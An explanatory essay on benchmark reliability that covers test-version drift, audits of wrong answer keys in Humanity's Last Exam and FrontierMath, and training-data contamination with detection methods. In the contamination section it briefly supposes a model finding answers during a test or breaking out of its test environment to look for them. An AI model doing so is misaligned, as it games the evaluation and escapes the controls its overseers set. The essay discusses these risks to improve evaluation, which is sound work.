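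The cut-off was a sensible way to save money. A model at or below 10% had solved at most four of the 48 problems, and it was unlikely to solve one that most of the stronger models failed. One problem is also worth only 2.1 points, less than the standard error of six points that Epoch AI gives for a model that scores 19%. But only the stronger models could gain those points, so the correction could widen their lead over the weaker ones but not narrow it.

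Readers need the log to work any of this out. Epoch AI changed the version number even when it had only upgraded the software that runs the tests. Most readers will never need that information, but someone who finds an odd jump in the scores in December 2025 can check whether the software changed that month.

### Measuring the change in the test

Readers can see from a version number that two scores may not be comparable, but not how much the versions differ. A frozen harness avoids the problem for as long as it lasts, because every model runs under the same conditions. When the organisers have to change something, they can measure the effect by running an old model on the new version as an anchor. Any change in that model's score must come from the test or from chance.

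Suppose model A scored 60% on version 1 of a benchmark, and a year later model B scores 66% on version 2. B seems to be six points better. The organisers then run A on version 2 and it scores 65%. The difference splits into two parts:

66 − 60 = (66 − 65) + (65 − 60)

The first bracket, which compares two models on the same test, is one point. The second, which compares the same model on two tests, is five. So B's real gain is one point, and the change to the test added the other five.

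Even the one-point difference is doubtful. If the benchmark has 500 items, each score has a standard error of about two points, so A and B might be equally good.

The calculation also depends on which version is used to compare the two models. If B scored 64% on version 1, it would lead A by four points on the old test and by one on the new, so no single number would describe the gain. This will happen whenever a change helps some models more than others, as a higher token limit helps models that were running out of tokens. Organisers should therefore use several anchors, some weak and some strong, and also run the new model on the old version if they can afford it.

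Ornithologists can't send the volunteers of 1966 out again with the skills and hearing they had then, but a benchmark's organisers can rerun an old model on the new test, provided the model still exists. Vendors withdraw models, and they can alter one without changing its name, so the safest anchor is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep.

### Keeping comparable records

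These methods work within a single benchmark. Readers also compare scores from company announcements, academic papers and leaderboards, where the harness is often unknown. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets, found conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. A long investigation revealed that the testers had used different harnesses.

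Every Eval Ever, a community project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, tries to make such cases easier to solve. It records every result in the same format, listing who produced it, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings they used, and how to interpret the score. Contributors have supplied about 230,000 results so far. Each record has a unique identifier, and nobody can delete it or quietly overwrite it. If two records conflict, both stay visible.

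The project's weakness is that contributors often have to leave fields blank. IBM Research reports that vendors named the platform that served their model in only 2% of cases, and gave important settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, in less than a quarter. The format also only partly fits votes like Arena's. Even so, readers can see from a blank field that a comparison is risky, which they can't see from a score alone on a leaderboard.

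Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announces a related scheme that began with four benchmarks. A benchmark's organisers publish a file that specifies how to run it, and reported results must follow that file. Any user can submit a score for any model with a link to the evidence, and a badge marks results that can be reproduced. The site keeps a history of every addition and change, so readers can see when a score moved.

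The people who own a model's page can close a submission and hide the result. That is a serious flaw in a record meant to be independent of vendors, who have the most to gain from hiding a low score. Every Eval Ever's rule that conflicting records both stay visible is better suited to an independent record.

Neither scheme makes incompatible scores comparable. If one laboratory ran a model with a code interpreter and another ran it without one, perfect records will show why the scores differ, but someone still has to rerun the model with the same setup.

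### Whether to freeze a bad protocol

The best argument against frozen protocols is that they keep their faults. OpenAI reasonably complained about ARC-AGI-3, since few people would think it fair to judge a player who had to forget the game's rules after every move. The Leipzig organisers had good reason to turn code execution off in the spring, but keeping it off in September would have hidden 22 correct answers. FrontierMath's old token limit caused the same problem once models began to think for longer. A setting can be harmless when the organisers choose it and unfair a year later, so freezing a harness can itself cause a kind of drift.

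Changing the harness whenever a vendor objects would be worse. Five weeks after OpenAI published its complaint, ARC Prize announced its results with "a new provider adapter harness", as it called it in a post quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). The change may well have been right, but once each vendor's models run with that vendor's own features, a score describes the model and the features together, and rival models are no longer tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize limited the harm by keeping the standard harness and publishing both scores. If it had replaced the old harness, nobody could have told how much of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the model.

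Organisers should fix faults in a new version of the test and run it alongside the old one for a while. They should also write down in advance what counts as a fault, so that the decision to fix something doesn't depend on whose model is losing.

Running both versions is expensive. Astra's two headline runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $45,000 together, far more than most volunteers can spend. It is cheaper to run the anchors on a random sample of the items. Epoch AI also used a random sample when the company hosting DeepSeek-V3.2 returned too many errors. It tested the model on 100 problems from FrontierMath's easier tiers and reported a larger standard error. A hundred items would be plenty to reveal a shift as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3, but would probably miss a shift of two or three points.

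## Validation: how contributed questions and answers are checked

Validation means checking questions, answers or votes, either before or after they count toward the results. This is needed because running every model the same way doesn't fix a wrong answer key, which can reward a model that repeats the question writer's mistake.

### How citizen science projects check their data

Expert review is the most common way to check data in citizen science. Wiggins, Newman and colleagues (2011), in *Mechanisms for Data Quality and Validation in Citizen Science*, asked the organisers of mostly North American projects how they validated their data. Of the 60 projects that answered, 77% used expert review, 40% collected photos, and 23% had several people repeat the same task. Only two tested participants on control items, for which the organisers already knew the right answer. Three-quarters combined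 several methods.

Many citizen science projects don't publish how they check their data. Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021), in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, looked for the verification methods of 259 ecological schemes and found no information for 117 of them. Of the other 142 schemes, 118 relied on experts, 24 on agreement among participants and 14 on automatic checks, with some using more than one method. The 117 may have had good checks, but people using their data couldn't know.

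Projects combine methods because each catches a different sort of mistake. Training and tests help prevent mistakes caused by ignorance. The Monarch Larva Monitoring Project, for example, trains its volunteers in workshops of 4 to 11 hours, and according to *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, they seem to do at least as well as hired field assistants. But volunteers who have passed a test can still be careless months later.

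Known-answer checks catch carelessness while volunteers are working. Stardust@home, whose volunteers search images for grains of interstellar dust, slips in images that professionals have already classified and tells volunteers how often they get them right. These checks only measure the kinds of mistake that the organisers thought to test for. Replication, which pools several people's answers, misses mistakes that most of them share, as with the Serengeti civets.

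Experts can catch some of those shared mistakes, but experts are scarce. Project FeederWatch, which collects volunteers' bird counts, uses a computer to flag unlikely species and unusually large numbers. Regional experts then ask the volunteer for photos and details. Over three years, only 1.3% of observations needed their attention. Baker and colleagues recommend this arrangement for ecological schemes generally, with automatic checks or agreement among participants settling most records and experts handling the rest. Experts also make mistakes. In aerial surveys in Alaska, single experienced observers recorded only 68% of the moose known to be there.

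Statistical correction deals with steady bias, such as the first-year undercounts in the Breeding Bird Survey.

Better volunteers won't fix errors that come from the protocol, however. Virginia Save-Our-Streams used to have volunteers record which creatures were in a stream, but not how many. This consistently made streams look healthier than they were, so the organisers switched to counts.

Most of these methods also work for benchmarks. A second expert can solve a question without seeing the answer key. Organisers can mix questions with deliberately wrong keys into the set that reviewers check, to measure how many they catch. They can also look for questions on which the strongest models do worse than the weak ones, which often suggests that the key is wrong.

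### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted questions that the best models of the time couldn't answer. They offered a prize pool of $500,000, tested each submission on several AI models before any reviewer saw it, and rejected questions the models could answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports about 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000 of these, which went on to human experts.

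Those experts did not have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The limit is understandable, because reviewing 13,000 questions once takes almost 1,100 hours at five minutes each. At an hour each, it would take one person more than six years of full-time work. But five minutes is rarely enough to check a research-level chemistry problem, and an expert in a neighbouring field may need that long just to understand it.

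After the exam came out, the organisers also ran a bug bounty that invited people to report faulty questions. So some of the checking took place when vendors could already quote scores on the exam.

### Why a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

Accepting only questions that the models fail keeps questions with wrong answer keys as well as hard ones, and the filter in AI4Math could have this effect. The rule distorts the result even if all the contributors are conscientious, as in the Virginia stream survey.

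Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% of them have wrong answer keys. The models fail 98% of the wrongly keyed questions, because they can only pass by matching the writer's mistake. They also fail 10% of the correctly keyed questions, and these failed questions are the hard ones the organisers want.

- Of the 50 wrongly keyed questions, 49 get through.
- Of the 950 sound questions, 95 get through.

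That leaves 144 questions, and 49 of them, or 34%, have wrong keys. If *e* is the share of wrong keys among the submissions, and the models fail a share *w* of the wrongly keyed questions and a share *s* of the sound ones, then

share of wrong keys after the filter = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*s*)

The next table keeps *e* at 5% and *w* at 98% and changes only how many sound questions the models fail.

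| Models fail this share of sound questions | Questions left out of 1,000 | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 524 | 9% |
| 25% | 287 | 17% |
| 10% | 144 | 34% |
| 2% | 68 | 72% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, even though the contributors in the table are equally careful. If a benchmark is built by the same procedure every year with newer models, the share of mistakes in it will therefore grow.

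In the example with 144 questions, human reviewers working after the filter would have to find 44 of the 49 wrong answer keys, without discarding any sound question, just to get back to the 5% error rate that the contributors started with. Five-minute reviews can't be expected to do that.

About 19% of the attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam passed the filter. If 5% of all attempts had wrong answer keys and 98% of those passed, about 26% of the questions that reached reviewers would have wrong keys. This is a rough illustration, because nobody knows the real share of wrong keys, and many attempts were probably new versions of the same question. Repeated attempts could make matters worse, because a writer who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may end up with one that is ambiguous instead of difficult.

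The filter did keep out easy questions, and we learn little from an exam that every model passes. FeederWatch's filter also flags unusual bird sightings, but it does so to give them more of the experts' time. A benchmark could do the same with questions that every model fails, treating each as unconfirmed until someone has checked it.

### What the audits of the exam found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29% (±3.7 points) had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse also released a smaller "Gold" set of questions that it had vetted.

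An answer that conflicts with the literature may still be right, because published papers contain mistakes and a contributor may have learned something in the laboratory that nobody has written up. But if the literature supports a different answer, it's hard to justify marking a model down for giving it.

The exam's organisers then had experts review a sample themselves. Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public questions as a whole and about 18% for those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. FutureHouse's margin of error goes down to 25.3%, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how many experts have to object. (The two sets of questions also differed somewhat.)

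Rejecting a question after a single objection is a severe standard. If three reviewers each object by mistake to one sound question in twenty, 14% of the sound questions will draw at least one objection. But requiring a majority can be too lenient in a specialised field, where the one dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows the subject. Organisers should choose the rule before they see the results.

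A third and much larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 public questions in two stages. First, outside experts separately judged each question, its answer and the explanation. AI models also tried each question eight times, and the auditors compared the models' answers with the key. In-house experts then reviewed all this evidence and approved 668 questions without changes.

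In the second stage, two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because experts disagreed, the answer depended on unusual assumptions, or nobody available knew enough to decide. Zhai and colleagues published these with a note of the expertise each one needs.

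More of the 2,500 questions were good than the 668, or 27%, that passed without revision or doubt. Many of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and some of the uncertain ones may also be sound.

The published scores give a better estimate of how many faults mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on text-only questions whose wording or answer key had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole text-only test. If the changed questions account for the whole gain, they make up 9.95/38.04 of the test, or about 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So Zhai and colleagues seem to have corrected the wording or answer key of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions, and there may be more errors among the uncertain ones.

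Some of the corrections look straightforward. One question described a patient with complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's movements. The original answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The revised answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

Others are open to argument. One question concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model suggests the next words and the main model accepts or rejects them. The writer asked how often the main model would accept if the same model did both jobs. The probability of accepting a word *t* is

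*r* = min(1, *P*<sub>main</sub>(*t*) / *P*<sub>draft</sub>(*t*))

The revised answer is that *r* is exactly 1, because identical models give equal probabilities. The original answer was less than 1, because the chip does the two calculations slightly differently and the results don't match perfectly. An engineer who had tried this on real hardware might well defend the original. The reviewers corrected it as an error, but the question may not have made clear whether it was about the algorithm or the machine.

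### FrontierMath's second version

Paying people to write questions doesn't prevent these errors. Professional mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI thought most flags were valid but waited for a full human review before publishing new scores.

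The second version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. That is more than the AI-assisted review had flagged, perhaps because the final count includes errors that weren't fatal. Epoch AI had found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January. The full review five months later corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7, so waiting for faults to turn up one at a time had missed most of them.

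Scores rose on the corrected version of FrontierMath, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, as would be expected if the errors had lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts. The errors would rarely have changed which of two models someone chose based on the benchmark, but they would have led people to underestimate how much research-level mathematics AI could do.

Wrong answer keys can still distort the ranking near the top of the scale. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 92% must have matched some of the wrong keys, yet it ranks above the model that made no mistakes.

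FrontierMath's errors also went unnoticed for longer because only twelve of its problems are public. Hardly anyone outside Epoch AI and OpenAI, which owns most of the problems, could have done this audit. FutureHouse, by contrast, could check Humanity's Last Exam without anyone's permission.

### When the checker has a stake

HLE-Verified comes entirely from Alibaba employees, including members of the team that builds its Qwen models. Vendors cite results on Humanity's Last Exam when comparing their models, and here one vendor decided which answers counted as correct. Zhai and colleagues report these scores on the text-only questions before and after their changes.

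| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 40.42% | 48.2% | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 38.95% | 46.8% | 7.85 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 33.35% | 43.3% | 9.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 30.00% | 38.8% | 8.80 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Alibaba) | 30.00% | 38.2% | 8.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 24.90% | 36.4% | 11.50 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 19.94% | 29.0% | 9.06 |

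The results show no sign that Alibaba favoured itself. Four of the six rival models gained more than Qwen did, and Qwen went from a tie with Claude Opus 4.5 to slightly behind it. The written summary doesn't fully match the table, though. It gives Qwen's gain as 8.92 points instead of 8.20, and several other gains differ too. The table also omits Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-Plus, one of the eight models the team says it tested. These may well be slips, but an outside reader would want them explained.

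An audit can favour one model even if every correction is right. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, are tested on a benchmark in which 100 of the 1,000 answer keys are wrong. Each model answers 40 of those 100 questions correctly, but only 20 of these are the same questions. The auditors use only model A to look for errors, so they find and fix the 40 keys that A's correct answers contradict. A's score rises by four percentage points and B's by only two, which puts A ahead.

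Using models from several vendors to look for errors reduces this bias. Zhai and colleagues used several, but describe them only as "multiple frontier multimodal solvers", so readers can't tell whether Qwen was among them.

FutureHouse had a different kind of stake, because its agents search the scientific literature and an audit that uses the literature as its standard helps promote them. The exam's organisers had reason to prefer a low error rate. People who can check such questions usually work in AI or have a reputation tied to the test, so organisers who refused help from anyone with a stake would get very little checking done.

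The case for accepting their help is that other people can verify a correction without trusting the person who proposed it. For example, an anatomist can look up where the oculomotor nerve begins. HLE-Verified makes this possible by publishing each revised question with its corrections and the reasons for them. Volunteers running a benchmark could go through such a list and adopt the changes that their own experts agree with.

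A volunteer-run evaluation should be more careful about adopting a vendor's edited benchmark as a whole than about accepting individual corrections. Experts can confirm that 300 corrections are right and still not notice that the auditors looked harder at some questions than others. Judgement matters most for the disputed questions, because moving a few dozen of them in or out of the test could change a close ranking without anyone making a false statement.

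### Letting AI check the tests it takes

AI models now do a good deal of this work because they are cheap, don't tire and are often right. The FrontierMath review flagged many errors that the mathematicians who vetted the problems had missed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built an AI agent that audits a benchmark one task at a time (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026). It looks for faults such as software that a task needs but doesn't mention, gaps in the instructions, and grading programs that reject some correct solutions. They argue that human annotators can't reliably catch these faults in complicated modern tasks.

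Many of the faults don't involve difficult science. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* lists mismatched labels, culturally biased questions, and formatting problems that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. A model can check thousands of items for these faults overnight. The forum post *Every benchmark is broken* recommends AI audits partly for this reason and reports that doing one didn't take long. It adds that the environments vendors use to train their models are very similar to benchmarks, so learning to fix one will make people better at fixing the other.

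Using models to check the answer key can bias the evaluation, because a model gains points when reviewers accept its answer in place of the key. This can happen even if no model is built to exploit the process. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and a tired reviewer may accept a wrong answer when four of them give it confidently. Zhai and colleagues sensibly treat agreement among models as a clue and leave the decision to experts. But experts who read a fluent argument for the model's answer before working on the problem are no longer giving an independent opinion.

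At least one expert should solve a flagged question before seeing the model's answer. The experts also shouldn't know which model flagged it or how a change would affect the ranking. If they can't settle the question, the organisers can set it aside, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 questions.

Organisers also need to check some of the questions that the AI did not flag, to estimate how many wrong answer keys it missed. Suppose it flags 300 of 1,000 questions, and experts confirm that 240 of those have wrong keys. The experts then check a random 100 of the other 700 and find five wrong keys. That suggests about 35 among all 700, so the benchmark had around 275 wrong keys and the AI found about 87% of them. Without the random sample, the experts would know only that a fifth of the flags were false alarms. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, but it reduces the bias from the example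 with models A and B because it can include wrong keys that the flagging model missed.

The audit's own software can go wrong too. Some audits alter a benchmark's items, for example by rewording them, to see whether the scores change. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) identify five classes of technical failure in such audits and demonstrate each on safety benchmarks. They warn that implementation details can produce a conclusion without leaving any trace in the reported numbers. An auditor should therefore publish the code and settings as well as the list of errors.

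Few volunteer projects can do all of this checking alone. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to provide consistent information on benchmarks' quality (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A standing service like this could save each project from inventing its own procedure. But Epoch AI also publishes its own benchmarks, so someone else should review those.

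### Doing without an answer key

Some organisers avoid wrong answer keys by setting questions that don't need one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, and a proof from a vendor's own model is as easy to check as any other. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other AIs solved none. People still have to check that the Lean version of a conjecture means the same as the original, because the computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The method also works only for questions that someone can write in a formal language.

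Human graders can judge a wider range of work, but grading takes a lot of expert time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five AI systems. Thirty experts met for two days in October to grade the solutions, without knowing which system wrote each one. Each of the 50 solutions took more than a day of expert time on average. At the same rate, checking the 2,500 public questions of Humanity's Last Exam would take one person about twelve years.

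## Contamination: how answers reach a model, and how to tell

A benchmark can have a perfect answer key and still mislead, because the model may already have the answers. Suppose a model can solve 50% of a benchmark's items by itself. A fifth of the items leaked into its training text, and it answers 95% of those correctly. Its score is then

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%

Nine of those points come from the leak. In general, a leak adds *L*(*m* − *a*) to the score, where *L* is the share of items that leaked, *m* is the model's accuracy on those items and *a* is its accuracy on the rest.

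A leak that raises a model's score from 50% to 59% can change a ranking, because it puts that model above a better one that scores 55% without having seen any of the items. The same leak would help a stronger model less, raising a score of 80% to 83%. However, bigger models may memorise more of what leaks. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a study of machine translation in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as in one with 1 billion.

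A score alone can't show whether a benchmark leaked. A model could score 59% by solving 59% of the items without having seen any of them, or by having seen about a third of the benchmark and solving 40% of the rest.

### Five routes to an answer

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types according to which remedies fail to stop each one. Their classification is for people who are about to publish a score and want to know which problems they haven't dealt with, whereas most earlier ones were meant for people building detectors.

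Direct contamination means that the test item itself, in any form, got into the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a clear case in Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. The data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported results. They have since fixed the error. Testing can also leak items. According to an estimate that Angulo and colleagues cite, researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. Keeping the items from both the public and the vendors prevents direct contamination.

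Derivative contamination occurs when a model has trained on the source a question was written from. If the items in a genetics benchmark come from published case reports, for example, the model may have trained on those reports. Keeping the items completely private doesn't help, because the information was public before the items existed. Writers can reduce the problem by asking questions that no single source answers.

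Temporal contamination happens when a model's training text includes an answer that was discovered after the item's sources were written. For example, an item might present the evidence available in 2015 and ask which gene causes a disease. None of the writer's sources gives the answer, but a model trained after researchers identified the gene can recall it. Choosing sources carefully therefore isn't enough, and the item has to concern something still unresolved at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

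That remedy doesn't prevent distributional contamination either, because the item can be new. A model may solve a new word problem because it has seen thousands like it, and then fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Organisers can test for this by making such changes, or publish a procedure that generates fresh items.

Acquired contamination happens when a model finds the answer during the test, so no remedy that concerns training prevents it. A coding agent may come across the official fix in a project's version history, or a model with web access may find the benchmark and its answers online. A very capable model might break out of the test environment to look for them. The main defences are to remove answers from the environment, cut off the network and review what the model did.

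A held-out set closes only the direct route, because it controls only where the test items go. The case reports are still on the web, researchers can still find the gene, and a model can still recognize a familiar pattern. Holding items out gives some protection against acquisition, since a model can't look up a file that isn't online. But the model can still look up the paper behind an item, or find an answer that someone left in the test environment.

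### Hard cases

Angulo and colleagues classify reworded items, which could seem to fit more than one type of contamination, by asking whether holding out the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. A paraphrase or translation exists only because somebody had the item, so it counts as direct contamination. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes three ways this happens: a dishonest publisher rewords items to get them past filters, another model produces near-copies as synthetic training data, or people discuss the questions online in their own words. In a 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, training on reworded items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the benchmark.

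The rule works in principle, but it depends on where the training text came from, which outsiders often can't see. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo 3's training data that does the same job by a different method. If its author was rewording the MBPP exercise, the contamination is direct. If the author had never heard of MBPP, which seems likelier for such a common task, the function would have been in the training data even if the benchmark had been held out. The contamination is then distributional, though the model benefits just as much.

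A new item written from a published paper is derivative, but how much having seen the paper helps a model depends on the question. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of question from scientific papers. For one, they removed words from the abstract and asked the model to fill them in. For the other, they used a language model to turn a theorem into a multi-step problem. They then took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step problems. Forty papers is a small sample, but the difference is large. Questions that require a model to work something out give it less chance to rely on memory.

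Training on a test's source material isn't always contamination. A model that does well on BertaQA's questions about Basque culture because it was trained on texts about Basque culture has the knowledge the test is meant to measure. That training becomes contamination if the organisers present the score as a measure of reasoning.

A mathematician might write an item from an unpublished result and publish the result a year later. The answer can then appear in the training data of later models, even if the item itself stays secret. This is closest to temporal contamination.

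Contamination is hardest to judge when a new problem follows a familiar template, because people also learn mathematics by practising on similar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or close variants of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 87%, and it rose just as much on the half it hadn't seen. On TrueDetective, a related test, its accuracy stayed at around 28%. The model seems to have learned how to do MuSR without getting better at reasoning generally. However, it was near chance on TrueDetective from the start, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

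The same experiment on MBPP had a different result. Training on variants of its exercises raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, which probably counts as learning.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic dose. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and trained three models on MuSR variants at that rate. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen MuSR items than versions trained without the variants. (In Olmo 3's case, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse during training.)

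To test for distributional contamination, Angulo and colleagues ask organisers to choose a set of variations before scoring, such as new names and numbers, and report the scores on the original and altered items with margins of error. They don't set a threshold for contamination. A clear drop on the altered items is evidence that the model relies on the template, but not proof, because the changes may have accidentally made the items harder.

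### What evaluation reports disclose

Angulo and colleagues checked whether published evaluations deal with these problems by auditing 41 documents: 12 system cards, which vendors publish about their models, 20 papers introducing benchmarks and 9 third-party reports. Two coders who hadn't helped design the study read each document separately. They marked each of eight items, including a control for each type of contamination, as fully reported, mentioned, absent or not applicable. They considered only the first capability benchmark in each document, so a system card that handled contamination well for a later benchmark got no credit for it.

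The coders often disagreed. The audit measures their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the 29 documents in the main part of the study, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. When one coder marked some documents a second time, kappa between the two sets of marks was 0.84.

A kappa of zero can make agreement look worse than it is. The coders agreed on derivative contamination in 79% of documents, but they marked almost every document "absent", so they would have agreed most of the time by chance. The result for acquired contamination is a real problem because agreement was only 55%, and a second measure that allows for rare categories also fell below the standard the team had set in advance. Most of the remaining disagreements were about whether acquired contamination could apply to the evaluation.

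One author settled the disputed marks. The audit excluded three documents, and of the remaining 38, two fully reported a control for direct contamination, none for derivative, three for temporal and three for distributional. Among the 21 documents where the model could have had access to anything outside itself, one fully reported a control for acquired contamination. No document covered all five types, and no system card fully reported a control for any of them.

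Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Neither coder found a document that fully reported a control for derivative contamination, so that result doesn't depend on who settled the disputes. The figure for acquired contamination is 5%, but could have been anywhere from 0% to 45% if the disputes had been settled differently. The audit is good evidence that full disclosure is rare for the first four types, but weak evidence about disclosure for acquired contamination.

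### Searching the training text

Because the documents contain so little information, outsiders have to look for contamination themselves. The most obvious method is to search the training text for the items. A standard filter breaks each item into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words or word fragments, and flags any training document that contains one of them. The filter OpenAI described for GPT-4 looked for shared strings of 50 characters.

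These filters catch exact copies but miss most other duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues collected pairs in which a training example covered the same task as a benchmark item in different words, then reproduced several vendors' published filters and other common methods. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the methods removed 11% for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and less than 1% for MBPP.

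A better search compares meanings. Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model to find the training examples closest to each item and a language model to judge whether they were duplicates. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the rest. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The search probably undercounted duplicates, because the language model missed some that people had confirmed.

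Either kind of search requires the training data. For a closed model, only the vendor can run the search, and everyone else has to trust the vendor's account of what it searched for and found.

### Testing whether the model knows the order

Outsiders can sometimes detect memorised items without the training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so anyone who can see these probabilities can work out how likely the model finds a whole text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used this to test whether a model had memorised a benchmark's file:

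1. Put the items in their published order and calculate how probable the model finds the text.
2. Shuffle the items and calculate it again, many times over.
3. See whether the published order is more probable than the shuffled ones.

If the order of the items is arbitrary and the model has never seen the file, the published order is equivalent to another shuffle. With 100 shuffles, the model has a 1 in 101 chance of assigning the published order the highest probability. Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version, which splits the items into groups and tests whether the model assigns the published order within each group a higher probability, on average, than shuffled orders.

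The researchers tested the method by training a small model on text that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, but none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, it became reliable at around four copies of a test set. It can't detect reworded items, or items copied one at a time from different places.

Oren and colleagues found little sign of contamination in the public models they tested. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the method to multilingual benchmarks and flagged all but one of the models it tested with about 7 billion parameters. Those models may well have trained on the benchmarks, but the test also gives false alarms when the order of the questions isn't arbitrary, for example when neighbouring questions are about the same passage. Oren and colleagues suspected this in at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU. Volunteers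 can prevent these false alarms by shuffling their items before publishing them and saying that they did.

Newer methods use the same probabilities in other ways, but they haven't proved dependable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested three of them on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026). Of 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

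One of the three, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect items with similar items that the model was definitely not trained on. In one series of tests where the two sets were closely matched, 28 of its 32 results were correct. But it wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on parts of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, probably because the comparison items differed in style or difficulty. Volunteers could avoid that mistake by randomly dividing their items into public and private sets. They would still need many items, since Zarzecki and colleagues used more than a thousand in each set.

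All these methods need the model's probabilities, which vendors of closed models increasingly withhold. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) try to do without them. They give a model the start of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeat the test after showing the model extracts from similar documents. The extracts usually improve the predictions if the document is new to the model, but tend to make them worse if the model has memorised it. In one example, the extracts corrected ten predictions and spoiled one in an unseen patent, but corrected two and spoiled eleven in a patent from the training data.

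On 11 open models with known training data, this test scored a dataset the model had seen higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. The unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, so differences in style may explain part of this success.

The test worked much less well on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually answered as a chatbot instead of continuing the text, so their results were unusable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the test did not clearly separate material they had probably seen from material from 2026. Lau and colleagues think this will get worse as models improve, because the extracts can do little to change the predictions of a model that already gets nearly every word right. Some vendors have also stopped letting users supply the start of a model's reply, which the test relies on.

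### Fresh questions, and how many it takes

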